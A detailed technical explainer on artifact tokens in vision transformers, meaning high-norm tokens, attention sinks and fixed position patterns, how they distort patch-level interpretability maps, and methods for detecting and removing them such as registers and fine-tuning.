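For the last three rows, the researchers picked one token at random from each image and trained a classifier to name the subject of the whole image from that token alone. An ordinary token is nearly useless for telling one type of aircraft from another. A high-norm token does almost as well as [CLS], even though its patch may show nothing but sky. Which ordinary or high-norm token is picked makes little difference, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points for both aircraft figures. The advantage of high-norm tokens over ordinary ones depends on the task, and is only about three points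 on ImageNet.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. The probe results fit this account, but they show only that the tokens contain this information, not that later layers use it. Its presence alone can distort a patch map. If a token in empty sky contains information about an aircraft elsewhere in the image, a feature for aircraft can be active there, and the map will mark the sky.

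### How well the findings hold in other models

Most of these experiments used a single model, and later studies have narrowed some of their conclusions and extended others. In *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, Bach, Bakker and colleagues (2025) found high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small, so these tokens don't occur only in large models. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) also reports that this model has many hot spots in irrelevant areas, and suggests DeiT-III's long training as a plausible cause.

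*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check of the original study, testing five of its claims on several sizes of DINO, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III.

The first claim, that artifacts are high-norm tokens, held for DINOv2-g, where the norm and attention maps look almost the same. It did not hold for DINOv2-L, the next size down, where some patches with ordinary norms dominate the attention map. Baxevanakis and colleagues call these high-attention tokens and argue that the original study treated two different things as one.

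A large norm does not directly increase the attention a token receives, because the model normalises tokens before computing attention. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches with unusually long keys but unusually short values. A long key can attract a lot of attention when it points the same way as the query. Because its value is short, such a patch adds little to the [CLS] token relative to its attention weight, so the attention map overstates its contribution.

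The two studies partly disagree about DINOv2-L. Darcet and colleagues list the Large size among those with high-norm tokens. The later study also found some in the model's output, but very few, though enough to spoil the norm map. Training may explain part of the difference. The public DINOv2-L was trained to imitate DINOv2-g, whereas the original comparison included sizes that have no public release, such as Tiny and Huge.

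The second claim was that training large models leads to high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this but also found these tokens in smaller models, including DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base. OpenCLIP Base had much higher norms than the larger OpenCLIP Huge. DINO and the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 had no high-norm tokens. Size alone therefore doesn't predict whether a model has them.

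The third claim, that high-norm tokens sit on redundant patches, held for DINOv2-g, OpenCLIP Base and DeiT-III Medium. The fourth, that they contain little local and much global information, held for the same three according to the study, but the numbers support it unevenly. The researchers compared the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model with the rest:

| Model | Position accuracy, rest / top 2% | Pixel error, rest / top 2% | ImageNet accuracy from one token, rest / top 2% |
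|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.48% / 7.60% | 337 / 926 | 50.04% / 68.33% |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.76% / 8.19% | 573 / 984 | 59.22% / 69.48% |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.53% / 7.05% | 801 / 1506 | 69.18% / 78.96% |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.05% / 19.18% | 383 / 522 | 55.61% / 57.00% |

In the first three models, high-norm tokens are clearly worse for reconstructing pixels and better for identifying the subject of the image. The position results are clear only in DINOv2-g. In OpenCLIP Base, predictions from high-norm tokens identified the exact patch slightly more often, but were further off on average when wrong. Ordinary tokens in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III already contain little readable information about position, so high-norm tokens cannot contain much less.

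The fifth claim was that registers remove the artifacts, which Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed for DINOv2, the only family they could test with registers.

The pattern did not hold in two hierarchical transformers, Swin and PVT, which merge their tokens into coarser grids as they go deeper. High-norm tokens in the Swin model were slightly better than the rest for reconstructing pixels, and the exact position of those in PVT-b2 could be recovered 100% of the time. A high norm therefore does not prove that a token has lost local information, at least outside the standard architecture.

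The study does not establish why the norms grow. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the high norms to a small set of neurons.

### Checking a new model

Size and training method are not enough to tell whether a model has artifact tokens, so each model needs its own check before anyone relies on its maps. The check starts by measuring token norms in the block output of every layer, before layer normalisation, for a few thousand images of the size that the maps will use. Baxevanakis and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The measurement must exclude the [CLS] token and any registers, because registers can have very high norms and would look like artifacts in the patches.

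The next step is to plot a histogram of the token norms for each layer. A logarithmic scale for the counts makes a group with only 2% of the tokens easier to see. Artifacts can disappear and return between layers, so a histogram of the last layer would not show whether a map from layer 12 has artifacts. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw artifacts in early layers, cleaner maps in the next few layers, and artifacts again in the second half of the network.

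Baxevanakis and colleagues describe three typical shapes for the distribution of token norms. OpenCLIP Base has two separate humps, and the tokens in the upper one cause bright patches in the maps. DeiT-III Small has a single hump, with most norms between 200 and 900, and a long tail up to about 1,400. Its maps look noisy all over, not just in a few distinct spots. DINOv2 Base has one narrow, symmetrical hump, and its maps are clean.

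If there are two humps, a threshold $\tau$ belongs in the gap between them. *Beyond Semantics* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders for CLIP, writes the rule as a mask over the patches:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert z_i \rVert_2 > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The value of $\tau$ can't be copied from one model to another. The cutoff of 150 that works for DINOv2-g would flag nearly every token in DeiT-III Small. $\tau$ may also need to change between layers of the same model, because each layer adds to the running sum and norms can grow with depth.

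Filtering at one gap in the norm histogram may also miss some outliers. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measured token norms on 10,000 images for SigLIP2-So400, an image-text model similar in purpose to CLIP, and found two groups of outliers. A single round of filtering removed the more obvious group but left the other largely intact, so it helps to plot the histogram again after removing the flagged tokens.

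#### The trouble with percentiles

Flagging the top 2% of tokens can't replace checking the histogram, because a percentile cut flags the same share of tokens whether or not the model has an artifact problem. For 5,000 images with 256 patches each, it flags 25,600 tokens. If the percentile applies to each image separately, it flags about five patches in every image, including images with no unusual tokens. In a model where 5% of the tokens are outliers, the same cut would miss more than half of them.

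The DINOv2 Small results in the table above show how misleading this can be. The model has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, yet the top 2% still did worse than the rest on position (19.18% against 28.05%) and on pixels. The two groups differ by less than one and a half points on image classification, which is evidence against the model storing global information in a few patches. Someone who saw only the position and pixel results might conclude that it does.

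The perfect position score for PVT-b2 may have a similar explanation. Its last layer has a 7 by 7 grid of tokens, so the top 2% of the 49 is about one token per image. If that token were always in the same corner, a probe could score 100% by always predicting that corner. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead attribute the score to PVT's convolutions, which they say preserve spatial information. They found that accuracy rose steadily as they restricted the test to tokens with higher norms, but that trend fits both explanations. One would have to check where the flagged tokens are to tell the two apart.

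If a histogram of token norms has only one hump, it is safest to set no threshold and report that the model has no distinct group of high-norm tokens.

#### Comparing with attention and probing for position

A token's norm does not measure how much attention it receives, so attention needs a separate check. One can plot each patch's attention weight from the [CLS] token, corrected for sequence length, against its norm. In a model like DINOv2-g, the same patches should stand out on both axes. In one like DINOv2-L, some patches will have very high attention but an ordinary norm. A norm threshold would miss these patches, and they would still distort the attention map.

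Plotting each attention head separately also helps. Darcet and colleagues found artifacts in every head of the last layer of a DINOv2-L model they trained, but some heads had more than others.

A high-attention token is suspicious when its patch is in a uniform area of the image. High attention alone doesn't make a token an artifact, since the patch may be important. If a patch on the aircraft gets ten times the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly, that is a good sign.

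A position probe then tests whether the suspicious tokens have lost local information. The probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a token's grid position, and its accuracy is compared on suspicious and ordinary tokens from held-out images. To avoid the possible problem with PVT, the ordinary tokens should come from the same grid positions as the suspicious ones.

The score also needs a baseline. On a 37-by-37 grid, random guessing picks the right patch 0.07% of the time, and always guessing the centre misses by 14.15 patches on average. On a 14-by-14 grid, always guessing the centre misses by only 5.35 patches on average, which is better than the average distance of 6.38 that Baxevanakis and colleagues report for high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP Base.

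If ordinary tokens also score poorly, as in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, the pixel probe is the better test. It may also be the better test for models with rotary position embeddings, which do not add position information to the tokens at the start.

All these measurements should use the same activations as the map. Darcet and colleagues found that OpenCLIP's artifacts were plainly visible in maps of the attention layer's queries and keys but absent from maps of its values. A clean value map supports using the values, but the block output may still contain artifacts.

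### Patterns that stay in the same place

Some artifacts don't have extreme norms, so norm thresholds miss them. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, found grid-like patterns in the output of Small and Base models that were hard to identify by their norms. The patterns stayed in roughly the same place from one image to the next, and in a video they kept their positions as the scene changed.

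Two further experiments suggested that the pattern came from the position embeddings. When the researchers gave DINOv2 an input of zeros instead of an image, the output had much the same pattern as for a photograph of a cat. When they trained a DINOv2 model without position embeddings, the pattern was absent.

They describe the token at position $i$ for image $x$ as a sum of three parts:

$$z_i(x) \approx f_i(x) + g_i + h_i(x).$$

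Here $f_i$ depends on the content of the image, $g_i$ depends only on the position, and $h_i$ covers what depends on both together. This suggests a simple test. If one averages the token at each position over $M$ images and subtracts the mean of all tokens, the content should largely cancel out:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_i(x_m) \;-\; \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j(x_m).$$

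When tokens are averaged over $M$ unrelated images, the remaining content shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. If a token's content typically has length 1, about 0.1 of it is left after 100 images and 0.02 after 2,500. Anything much larger than that depends on position. If a pattern is visible in a map of the length of $\bar g_i$, or when the intended readout is applied to $\bar g_i$, it will be present in every map from that model.

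In this test, an average over ordinary photographs contains real content as well as any artifacts, because photographs tend to have sky at the top and the main object in the middle. Random crops and flips reduce this problem. Noise and blank images avoid it, but they are unlike anything the model saw in training.

*AutoRASOR* (2026), which uses DINOv3 to operate an electron microscope, averaged the similarity maps of 45 micrographs. Micrographs are textures that look much the same everywhere, so if the anchor (the patch that the others are compared with) is at the edge, other patches near the edge should not be more similar to it than the rest. But the averaged maps had a glow around the edge when the anchor was at the edge, and around the centre when it was at the centre. The glow was stronger in the later layers.

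Nearby patches in one image can be similar for legitimate reasons, so comparing different images is a stricter test. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026, *INSID3*) mapped the similarity between an anchor in one photograph and the patches of another. With DINOv3, patches at the same coordinates as the anchor showed high similarity even when their content was unrelated, mostly in uniform background. This effect was much weaker with DINOv2.

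To measure the effect, Cuttano and colleagues ran a single image of random noise through the model and found the main directions $B$ along which its tokens varied. Since noise has no objects, they took these directions to represent position. They then removed them from the tokens of real images:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i\,(I - BB^\top).$$

In a test of matching points on objects between photographs, this correction raised DINOv3's accuracy from 45.0% to 50.0% and DINOv2's from 50.5% to 50.8%. A match counted as correct if it fell within a tolerance of 0.10. DINOv3's larger gain agrees with what the researchers saw in the maps. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses the same correction and computes the directions once for all images.

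The correction is fairly drastic, as its standard setting removes 500 directions, almost half of the 1,024 in a Large model. Cuttano and colleagues found that these directions contributed little to matching between images. They kept the original tokens for grouping patches within an image, where information about position helps. Comparing maps from before and after the correction is therefore most useful for diagnosis. If a bright area disappears after the correction, it probably reflected position more than content.

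It is unclear why DINOv3 has this bias. *What DINO saw* (2026) notes that DINOv3's rotary position embeddings were ostensibly a way to keep position out of the features. Cuttano and colleagues suspect that the model's Gram anchoring penalty causes the bias, but did not test this.

High-norm tokens also occur more often at some positions than at others. In the official DINOv2 model, Darcet and colleagues found vertical stripes of grid positions that had a high-norm token in more than 20% of images. They traced the stripes to the way the training code shrank the grid of position embeddings from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7. Correcting the resizing removed the stripes, but high-norm tokens still occurred more often near the border, where photographs mostly show background. Averages over many images can therefore reveal high-norm tokens as well as weaker patterns, and a histogram of norms helps to tell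 which is present.

### What the artifacts do to a map

The harm an artifact token does depends on the readout. In a norm map, its large norm stretches the colour scale, as the sky patch of norm 12 does in the small grid. Its effects on the other readouts are less obvious.

#### Principal components

Darcet and colleagues put the norms of the artifact tokens at roughly ten times the usual value. PCA works with squared lengths, so each of these tokens counts a hundred times as much as an ordinary one. If they make up 2.37% of all tokens, their share of the total squared norm is

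$$\frac{0.0237 \times 10^2}{0.0237 \times 10^2 + 0.9763 \times 1^2} = \frac{2.37}{3.35} \approx 71\%.$$

Consider an image of 256 patches in which six tokens have norm 10 and all point in the same direction, while the other 250 have norm 1 and point in many directions that average out to about zero. The variance along the direction of the six tokens is

$$\frac{6 \times 10^2}{256} - \left(\frac{6 \times 10}{256}\right)^2 \approx 2.29.$$

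The total variance of the ordinary tokens across all directions is only about 250/256, or 0.98. The first principal component will therefore separate six patches from the rest of the picture, which will be nearly uniform in colour.

If the six tokens point in six different directions, each direction has a variance of about 0.39. That may still be more than the variance of any single direction of ordinary content, because the content's total variance of 0.98 is spread over many directions. If so, all three colours can represent artifacts, and the picture will show almost nothing of the objects.

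Scaling every token to length 1 before the PCA reduces the six tokens' share from 71% to 2.3%. A more thorough solution is to compute the components without the flagged tokens and leave those patches grey in the map.

The same weighting affects any average of tokens. People often average the tokens within an object's outline to get an anchor for a similarity map. If the outline contains 20 patches and one patch's token has ten times the usual norm, that token counts as much as ten others, or about a third of the total. Scaling each token to length 1 before averaging also prevents this.

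#### Attention

Attention weights sum to 1, so more weight on one patch leaves less for the others. Suppose one of 256 patches receives half of the [CLS] token's attention, and ignore the small share that goes to tokens without a patch. The other 255 patches share the remaining half, so their average weight is 0.5/255, or about 0.002. On a colour scale from 0 to 0.5, their average brightness is 1/255 of the maximum. An ordinary digital image has brightness levels from 0 (black) to 255, so the average patch is at level 1. A patch on the object with five times that weight is at level 5 and still looks black.

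For a single head, the pattern among the other patches survives. The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the query and the two keys:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j - q_i \cdot k_k}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right).$$

An artifact changes the weights of all the other patches by the same factor. Capping the colour scale below the artifact's weight therefore makes the rest of the map visible again without changing its relative values.

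When a map averages attention over heads, changing the colour scale cannot undo the distortion caused by an artifact. Suppose an artifact takes 90% of the attention in one head and none in another. Ordinary patches receive 10% of the attention in the first head and all of it in the second, so the second head's pattern counts ten times as much in the average. Removing the artifact from each head and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 before averaging corrects this imbalance. However, the corrected map no longer shows the model's actual attention, because it omits what the model gave to the artifact.

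#### Cosine similarity

Artifact tokens distort cosine-similarity maps even though cosine similarity ignores their high norms. The measure depends entirely on direction, and an artifact token's direction no longer describes its patch.

As a simple model, suppose a token is the sum of a local part of length 1, which describes the patch, and an added part of length $r$ at right angles to it. Its cosine similarity to a clean token with the same local part is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. Two artifact tokens with the same added part but unrelated local parts have a similarity of $r^2/(1+r^2)$.

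| Length $r$ of the added part | Norm of the token | Similarity to a clean patch with the same content | Similarity to an artifact token with unrelated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

When the added part has length 10, the token for a patch of sky hardly resembles the tokens for the sky around it but is almost identical to an artifact token on a wall. Scaling the tokens to length 1 doesn't change these similarities. Real high-norm tokens may be worse than in this model, because the probes indicate that they also lose some of their local content.

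In the row for $r = 1$, the norm is 1.4 times the usual value. That is well within the range of ordinary tokens in most models, so a norm threshold would miss the artifact there, yet the similarity between unrelated patches has already risen from 0 to 0.5. This is consistent with the examples from Yang and colleagues, in which artifacts without extreme norms led to noisy clusters and unreliable similarity maps.

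The same reasoning applies to text similarity and SAE features, because both compare a token with fixed directions. If the added part of a token happens to point towards the text embedding for "aircraft", a patch of sky will score high for that word.

A model can also fail in this way without any high-norm tokens. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, mapped the cosine similarity between each patch token and the [CLS] token. They counted how often the highest-scoring patch fell inside the human-annotated box around the main object.

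| Model | High-norm tokens | Top patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained on labels | no | 68.4% |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | yes | 42.7% |
| The same with registers | no | 41.5% |
| DINO, vision transformer | no | 45.3% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | yes | 39.8% |
| The same with registers | no | 37.6% |

The models with registers pass a norm check, but their top patch lands on the object slightly less often than before. Even these figures may be too high, because a box also contains some background and the top patch will often land in a large box by chance.

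Shi and colleagues then tested whether the high-scoring patches mattered for the classification by removing patches from the input image, highest scores first, and running a Base-size model on the rest. Removing more than half of the patches did not reduce the model's accuracy on ImageNet, and in some cases raised it by about a percentage point. Removing the 70% with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by up to 60%, so the original map came close to reversing which patches mattered.

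## Where artifact tokens come from and how to remove them

A small number of neurons create the high-norm tokens in the two models that researchers have examined most closely. Jiang and colleagues traced these neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a Base-size model with 16-pixel patches, and then repeated the main steps in DINOv2-L. Their work shows how a trained network produces the tokens, but it is less clear why training leads to this, which Baxevanakis and colleagues call an open question.

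### The neurons behind high-norm tokens

The researchers ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through OpenCLIP and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention block and every MLP. This maximum jumped after the MLP of layer 6. The largest attention weight from the [CLS] token to any patch rose immediately afterwards, which suggests that the high-norm tokens cause the concentrated attention rather than result from it.

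A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP. It has an activation $a_n(i)$ for each token $i$ and a fixed vector of output weights $w_n$. Apart from a constant offset, the MLP's update to token $i$ is

$$m^i = \sum_n a_n(i)\, w_n.$$

A neuron that is very active at a token therefore adds a long vector to it. If several such neurons have similar output weights, the vectors they add reinforce one another. Ten vectors of length 10 sum to a vector of length 100 if they point in the same direction, but only about 32 if they are at right angles to one another.

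Jiang and colleagues compared layer-6 activations at each image's highest-norm patch with those at a random ordinary patch. At the highest-norm patch, most neurons were close to zero, while fewer than ten had consistently large activations across images. Maps of individual neurons from this group showed that they were active at all the high-norm patches in an image, including the less extreme ones. Similar neurons in layer 5, unlike randomly chosen ones, have large output weights in the same few channels, so their contributions add up.

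The researchers call these register neurons and find them with a simple search:

1. Choose a set of images, a norm threshold, the last layer to search and the number of neurons to keep.
2. In each image, list the positions $O_i$ whose patch tokens exceed the threshold.
3. For every neuron up to the chosen layer, average its activation over those positions, and then over the images.
4. Keep the neurons with the highest averages.

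For neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ and $M$ images, the score is

$$\text{score}_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(I_i, p).$$

The settings for OpenCLIP were a threshold of 75, a search up to layer 5, and 10 neurons kept. For DINOv2-L, they were 150, layer 17, and 45 neurons. Changing register neurons up to layer 5 is enough for OpenCLIP, even though the norms jump in layer 6, because these earlier neurons influence the register neurons in layer 6.

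The score uses only high-norm positions, so a neuron that is strongly active everywhere would also rank highly. Mapping the selected neurons on a few images is a quick way to check for this.

To show that the neurons control where the high-norm tokens appear, Jiang and colleagues moved the tokens. For each register neuron, they took its highest activation in the image, copied it to a set of target positions $T$, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else:

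$$a'_n(p) = \begin{cases} \max_q a_n(q) & \text{if } p \in T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the researchers targeted a random patch, that patch gained the high norm and high attention, and the other patches lost theirs. They could also arrange the high-norm tokens in the shape of a heart. The same edit on random neurons had little effect. Giving those neurons the large activations copied from register neurons also failed, so the direction of the output weights matters as well as the size of the activation.

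DINOv2-L behaves similarly. The norms jump at the MLP of layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons have consistently high activations at the top patch. The largest norm then falls in the last layer, so Jiang and colleagues identified the high-norm tokens one layer earlier. This drop may be why Baxevanakis and colleagues, who measured norms at the model's output, found so few high-norm tokens.

### What the model loses without them

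Setting the register neurons to zero at every position removes the high-norm tokens, but it also damages the model. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where it classifies each image by comparing it with category names, fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. A remedy therefore has to replace whatever the high-norm tokens do for the rest of the network.

A second experiment suggests that this job is quite simple. The researchers kept the neurons at zero and gave each attention head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$, known as an attention bias. These vectors were averages over 1,000 images, so they contained nothing specific to the image being classified. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, with no high-norm tokens in any layer.

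This result complicates the account from Darcet and colleagues, in which the network uses these tokens to store information about the whole image and retrieve it later. Their probes show that the tokens contain this information. But if a constant can replace the tokens without any loss of accuracy, OpenCLIP does not need to retrieve that information for this task. The experiment covers one model and one task, and finer distinctions, such as between types of aircraft, might depend more on that information.

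The content of the affected patch, however, seems to be lost. CLIP is vulnerable to "typographic attacks", in which a word written on an object makes the model name the word instead of the object. The attack succeeded on 50.5% of about 1,000 such images. When Jiang and colleagues moved high-norm tokens onto the patches containing the text, the rate fell to 7.5%. Covering the text in the input image with its average colour gave almost the same rate, 7.6%. High-norm tokens therefore probably hide whatever else their patches show, in which case no adjustment to the finished map can recover it.

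### Massive activations and attention sinks

Language models show two similar phenomena, massive activations and attention sinks. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few channels of a few tokens. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens although it has little relevant content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that heavy attention alone does not make a token a sink. They report that the sinks in vision transformers are usually patches of plain background.

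Normalisation links the two phenomena. Suppose a token is the sum of a long vector $Mu$, where the unit vector $u$ is the same for every such token, and a short vector $c$ that depends on the image. If $M$ is 10 and $c$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $u$, the cosine similarity between the token and $u$ is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995. After normalisation, the next block receives nearly the same input for every such token in every image, and computes nearly the same key and value from it. The tokens therefore act almost like a constant, which fits the finding that a constant key and value can replace them. A linear probe can still read information about the image from the small contribution of $c$.

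*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how extreme values appear and disappear in the Llama and Qwen language models. One or two early blocks, usually feed-forward blocks (the language-model name for MLPs), add the values. The residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The rise at layer 17 of DINOv2-L and the fall in its last layer look like the same pattern. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations in language models appear abruptly in one layer.

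Massive activations and attention sinks can also occur separately. Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation, which suppressed the massive activations but kept the attention sinks. They also found that they could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. So it is not surprising that DINOv2-L has high-attention tokens with ordinary norms.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), another study of language models, offers a reason why training produces the extreme values. It reports that the error signal used to adjust the weights also concentrates on the sink tokens, because it flows back along the same attention weights. Normalisation divides the signal reaching each token by the length of the token's vector, so tokens with very long vectors receive less of it. The paper therefore proposes that massive activations protect training from the concentrated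 signal. Consistent with this, a modification aimed at that signal greatly reduced the massive activations but left the sinks in place. This explanation remains a hypothesis for vision transformers.

#### Two uses for a sink in vision transformers

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers directly and found that sinks do two different things that look the same on an attention map.

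The first is to cancel a head's update. A head's attention weights have to sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add. If it puts nearly all the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, the update is close to zero too. Suppose a sink $s$ receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other tokens can then contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink's own value must satisfy

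$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, the sink's value can be no longer than 0.17.

The second use is to broadcast, which means the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink. In this case, the sink's value vector has ordinary length.

In DINOv2-g, sinks with very short value vectors (less than a fifth of the usual length) were mostly in the early and middle layers, and broadcasting sinks were mostly in the deeper ones. The main sink was the [CLS] token in the early layers and patch tokens in later ones. Only some heads had sinks. In DINOv2-L, certain heads had one in nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never did.

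Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final patch tokens. Zeroing a cancelling sink's value had little effect on these tokens, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. Zeroing a broadcasting sink's value changed the tokens a lot. Replacing that value with the sink value from a different image changed them much less, so most of what these heads broadcast is the same for every image. This agrees with the attention-bias experiment in OpenCLIP.

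If a head broadcasts a vector by adding it to every patch token, the differences between the tokens stay the same. Their principal components don't change either, because PCA subtracts the mean. Cosine similarities do change, and unrelated patches will usually look more alike. Subtracting the mean token before computing the similarities removes this effect.

### Covering the affected patches

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and changes only the picture. After flagging the artifact tokens, as described in the previous section, one can colour their patches grey or fill them in from their neighbours. If $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of unflagged patches next to patch $i$, the filled-in score is

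$$\tilde s_i = \operatorname{median}\{\, s_j : j \in \mathcal{N}(i) \,\}.$$

In the small grid used earlier, the sky patch with norm 12 has neighbours with norms 4, 3 and 4, so it gets a score of 4. The norms on the map then run from 2 to 5 instead of 2 to 12, and the pattern in the other patches becomes visible.

Filling in a patch assumes that it resembles its surroundings. This is often true, because high-norm tokens tend to appear in uniform areas, but a small bird in an empty sky would disappear. Grey is better for a map that serves as evidence, because it marks patches that their tokens don't reliably describe. If a feature's highest score falls on a flagged patch, that is a result to report.

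This remedy leaves the other tokens unchanged, including any information from the artifact tokens that reached them through attention. It is therefore fine for a figure but does little for a method that uses the tokens afterward.

### Test-time registers

A test-time register uses the procedure for moving high-norm tokens, but the target is a new token outside the image. This token starts as a vector of zeros appended to the sequence. At each register neuron, it receives the highest activation of any token, and the other tokens' activations are set to zero. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the extra token is dropped at the end. Forgetting to drop it also causes the indexing mistake described in the first section.

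The method requires no training, but it does require access to the network's internal activations, a norm threshold, and a set of images for finding the neurons. One register is enough. Jiang and colleagues compared the updates that registers add to the other tokens in the last attention layer of DINOv2-L, and the update from five registers had a cosine similarity of 0.985 to the update from one. Initializing the register with random numbers or the average patch token also made almost no difference.

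The patch tokens no longer had extreme norms, and the register took over the role of the high-norm tokens. A linear probe on the register alone classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, the same share as a probe on a high-norm token from the unedited model. Zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3% for OpenCLIP Base and 76.4% for OpenCLIP Large.

The maps improved too, though not by every measure. The researchers turned the [CLS] token's average attention map into an outline of the main object and compared it with human annotations. With a test-time register, OpenCLIP's mIoU rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. DINOv2's mIoU rose only from 38.3% to 38.9%. The version of DINOv2 trained with registers had an mIoU of just 33.9%, although it labelled more pixels correctly than the original (91.4% against 87.6%). Matching an outline also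 doesn't establish that the attention map shows what the model used to produce its output.

The method also works inside larger systems. Jiang and colleagues added a register to the CLIP image network of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and maps of the language model's attention to the image became cleaner. However, *Mind the Spike* (2026) reports that while some sinks in these systems come from high-norm tokens in the vision transformer, others arise inside the language model. A register in the vision transformer does not prevent the latter.

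A single edit may also not be enough. SigLIP2 has two sources of outliers, and *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* reports that applying test-time registers repeatedly reduced the outliers and improved images generated from the model's features.

Jiang and colleagues developed the method on CLIP-type models and DINOv2. They looked only at neurons and acknowledged that attention layers and position embeddings might also contribute to high-norm tokens. A test-time register can't be expected to remove the fixed position patterns described in the previous section, because those can occur without extreme norms.

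### Repairing a trained model

Several methods add a moderate amount of training to an existing model. They differ in what they treat as the cause of the artifacts.

#### Fine-tuning with SINDER

SINDER, a 2024 method by Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, fine-tunes DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a simpler alternative to retraining the model completely. The "singular defects" in the paper's full title refer to directions that the network's layers stretch much more than others. A matrix's leading singular direction is the one it stretches most.

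A simple model shows how this could create a high-norm token. Suppose each layer multiplies one direction by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. After ten layers, the part of a token in that direction is about 58 times as long. If it began at 2% of the token's length, it is now longer than the rest of the token, and every token that started with enough of it points the same way. SINDER adjusts the weights to reduce this stretching and penalizes tokens that differ sharply from their neighbours.

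This explanation is compatible with register neurons, because a few neurons with parallel output weights would make their MLP stretch one direction strongly. The two accounts may therefore describe the same defect at different levels.

Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the tokens, so a sparse autoencoder or classifier trained on the original tokens may give wrong results on the repaired ones. The smoothness penalty may also remove information about small objects, because their tokens, like artifacts, differ from those around them.

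#### Separating position from content

Denoising Vision Transformers (Yang et al.) targets patterns that stay in the same place from image to image. For each token, it estimates the content and position parts of the decomposition given earlier.

To separate these parts, the method runs many crops of the same picture through the model and fits them all together, because a single image is not enough. If a wheel moves from the left of one crop to the right of another, its content part should move with it, while the position part stays at the same place in the grid. The fitting is slow because it must be repeated for every picture. A second stage therefore leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small transformer block to predict the cleaned tokens directly from the ordinary ones.

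Mizrahi and colleagues object that position information is useful, and that removing all of it severely weakens the features for tasks that depend on where things are relative to one another. They are presenting a competing method, but the objection is reasonable. Position is mostly a nuisance in a similarity map between two photographs, but removing it may also remove a feature that separates the left wheel of a car from the right one.

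Their own upsampler, ElasticDino, also corrects artifacts, because it can replace a bad vector with a clean one from nearby sky. It moves all channels together, which makes sense only if artifacts affect many channels in the same places. To test this, the researchers measured where the features change sharply in plain areas of 1,000 ImageNet images, after discarding those without a large enough plain area. In DINOv2, the channels correlated more with one another (0.29) than with the photograph (0.11). The figures for DINOv3 were 0.30 and 0.12.

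Moving existing vectors is safer than generating new ones, and the method keeps position information. But it learned where to move them by training on tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation, guided by the photograph, so the earlier caution about learned upsamplers also applies.

#### Adding registers by self-distillation

PH-Reg, short for "post hoc registers", is a 2025 method that adds registers to a trained model and trains it to use them. One copy of the model serves as a frozen teacher, and a second copy, the student, gets new register tokens. Training updates these tokens and a small part of the student's other weights, and requires no labels.

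The student must be trained on clean tokens, but the teacher's tokens contain artifacts. PH-Reg therefore runs the teacher on shifted and mirrored versions of the image, moves the resulting tokens back to their original positions and averages them. Artifacts land on different patches in different versions, so averaging removes much of their effect. For example, if an artifact adds an unwanted component of length 10 to a token and covers a given spot in 2% of the versions, the average at that spot contains an unwanted component of length 0.2.

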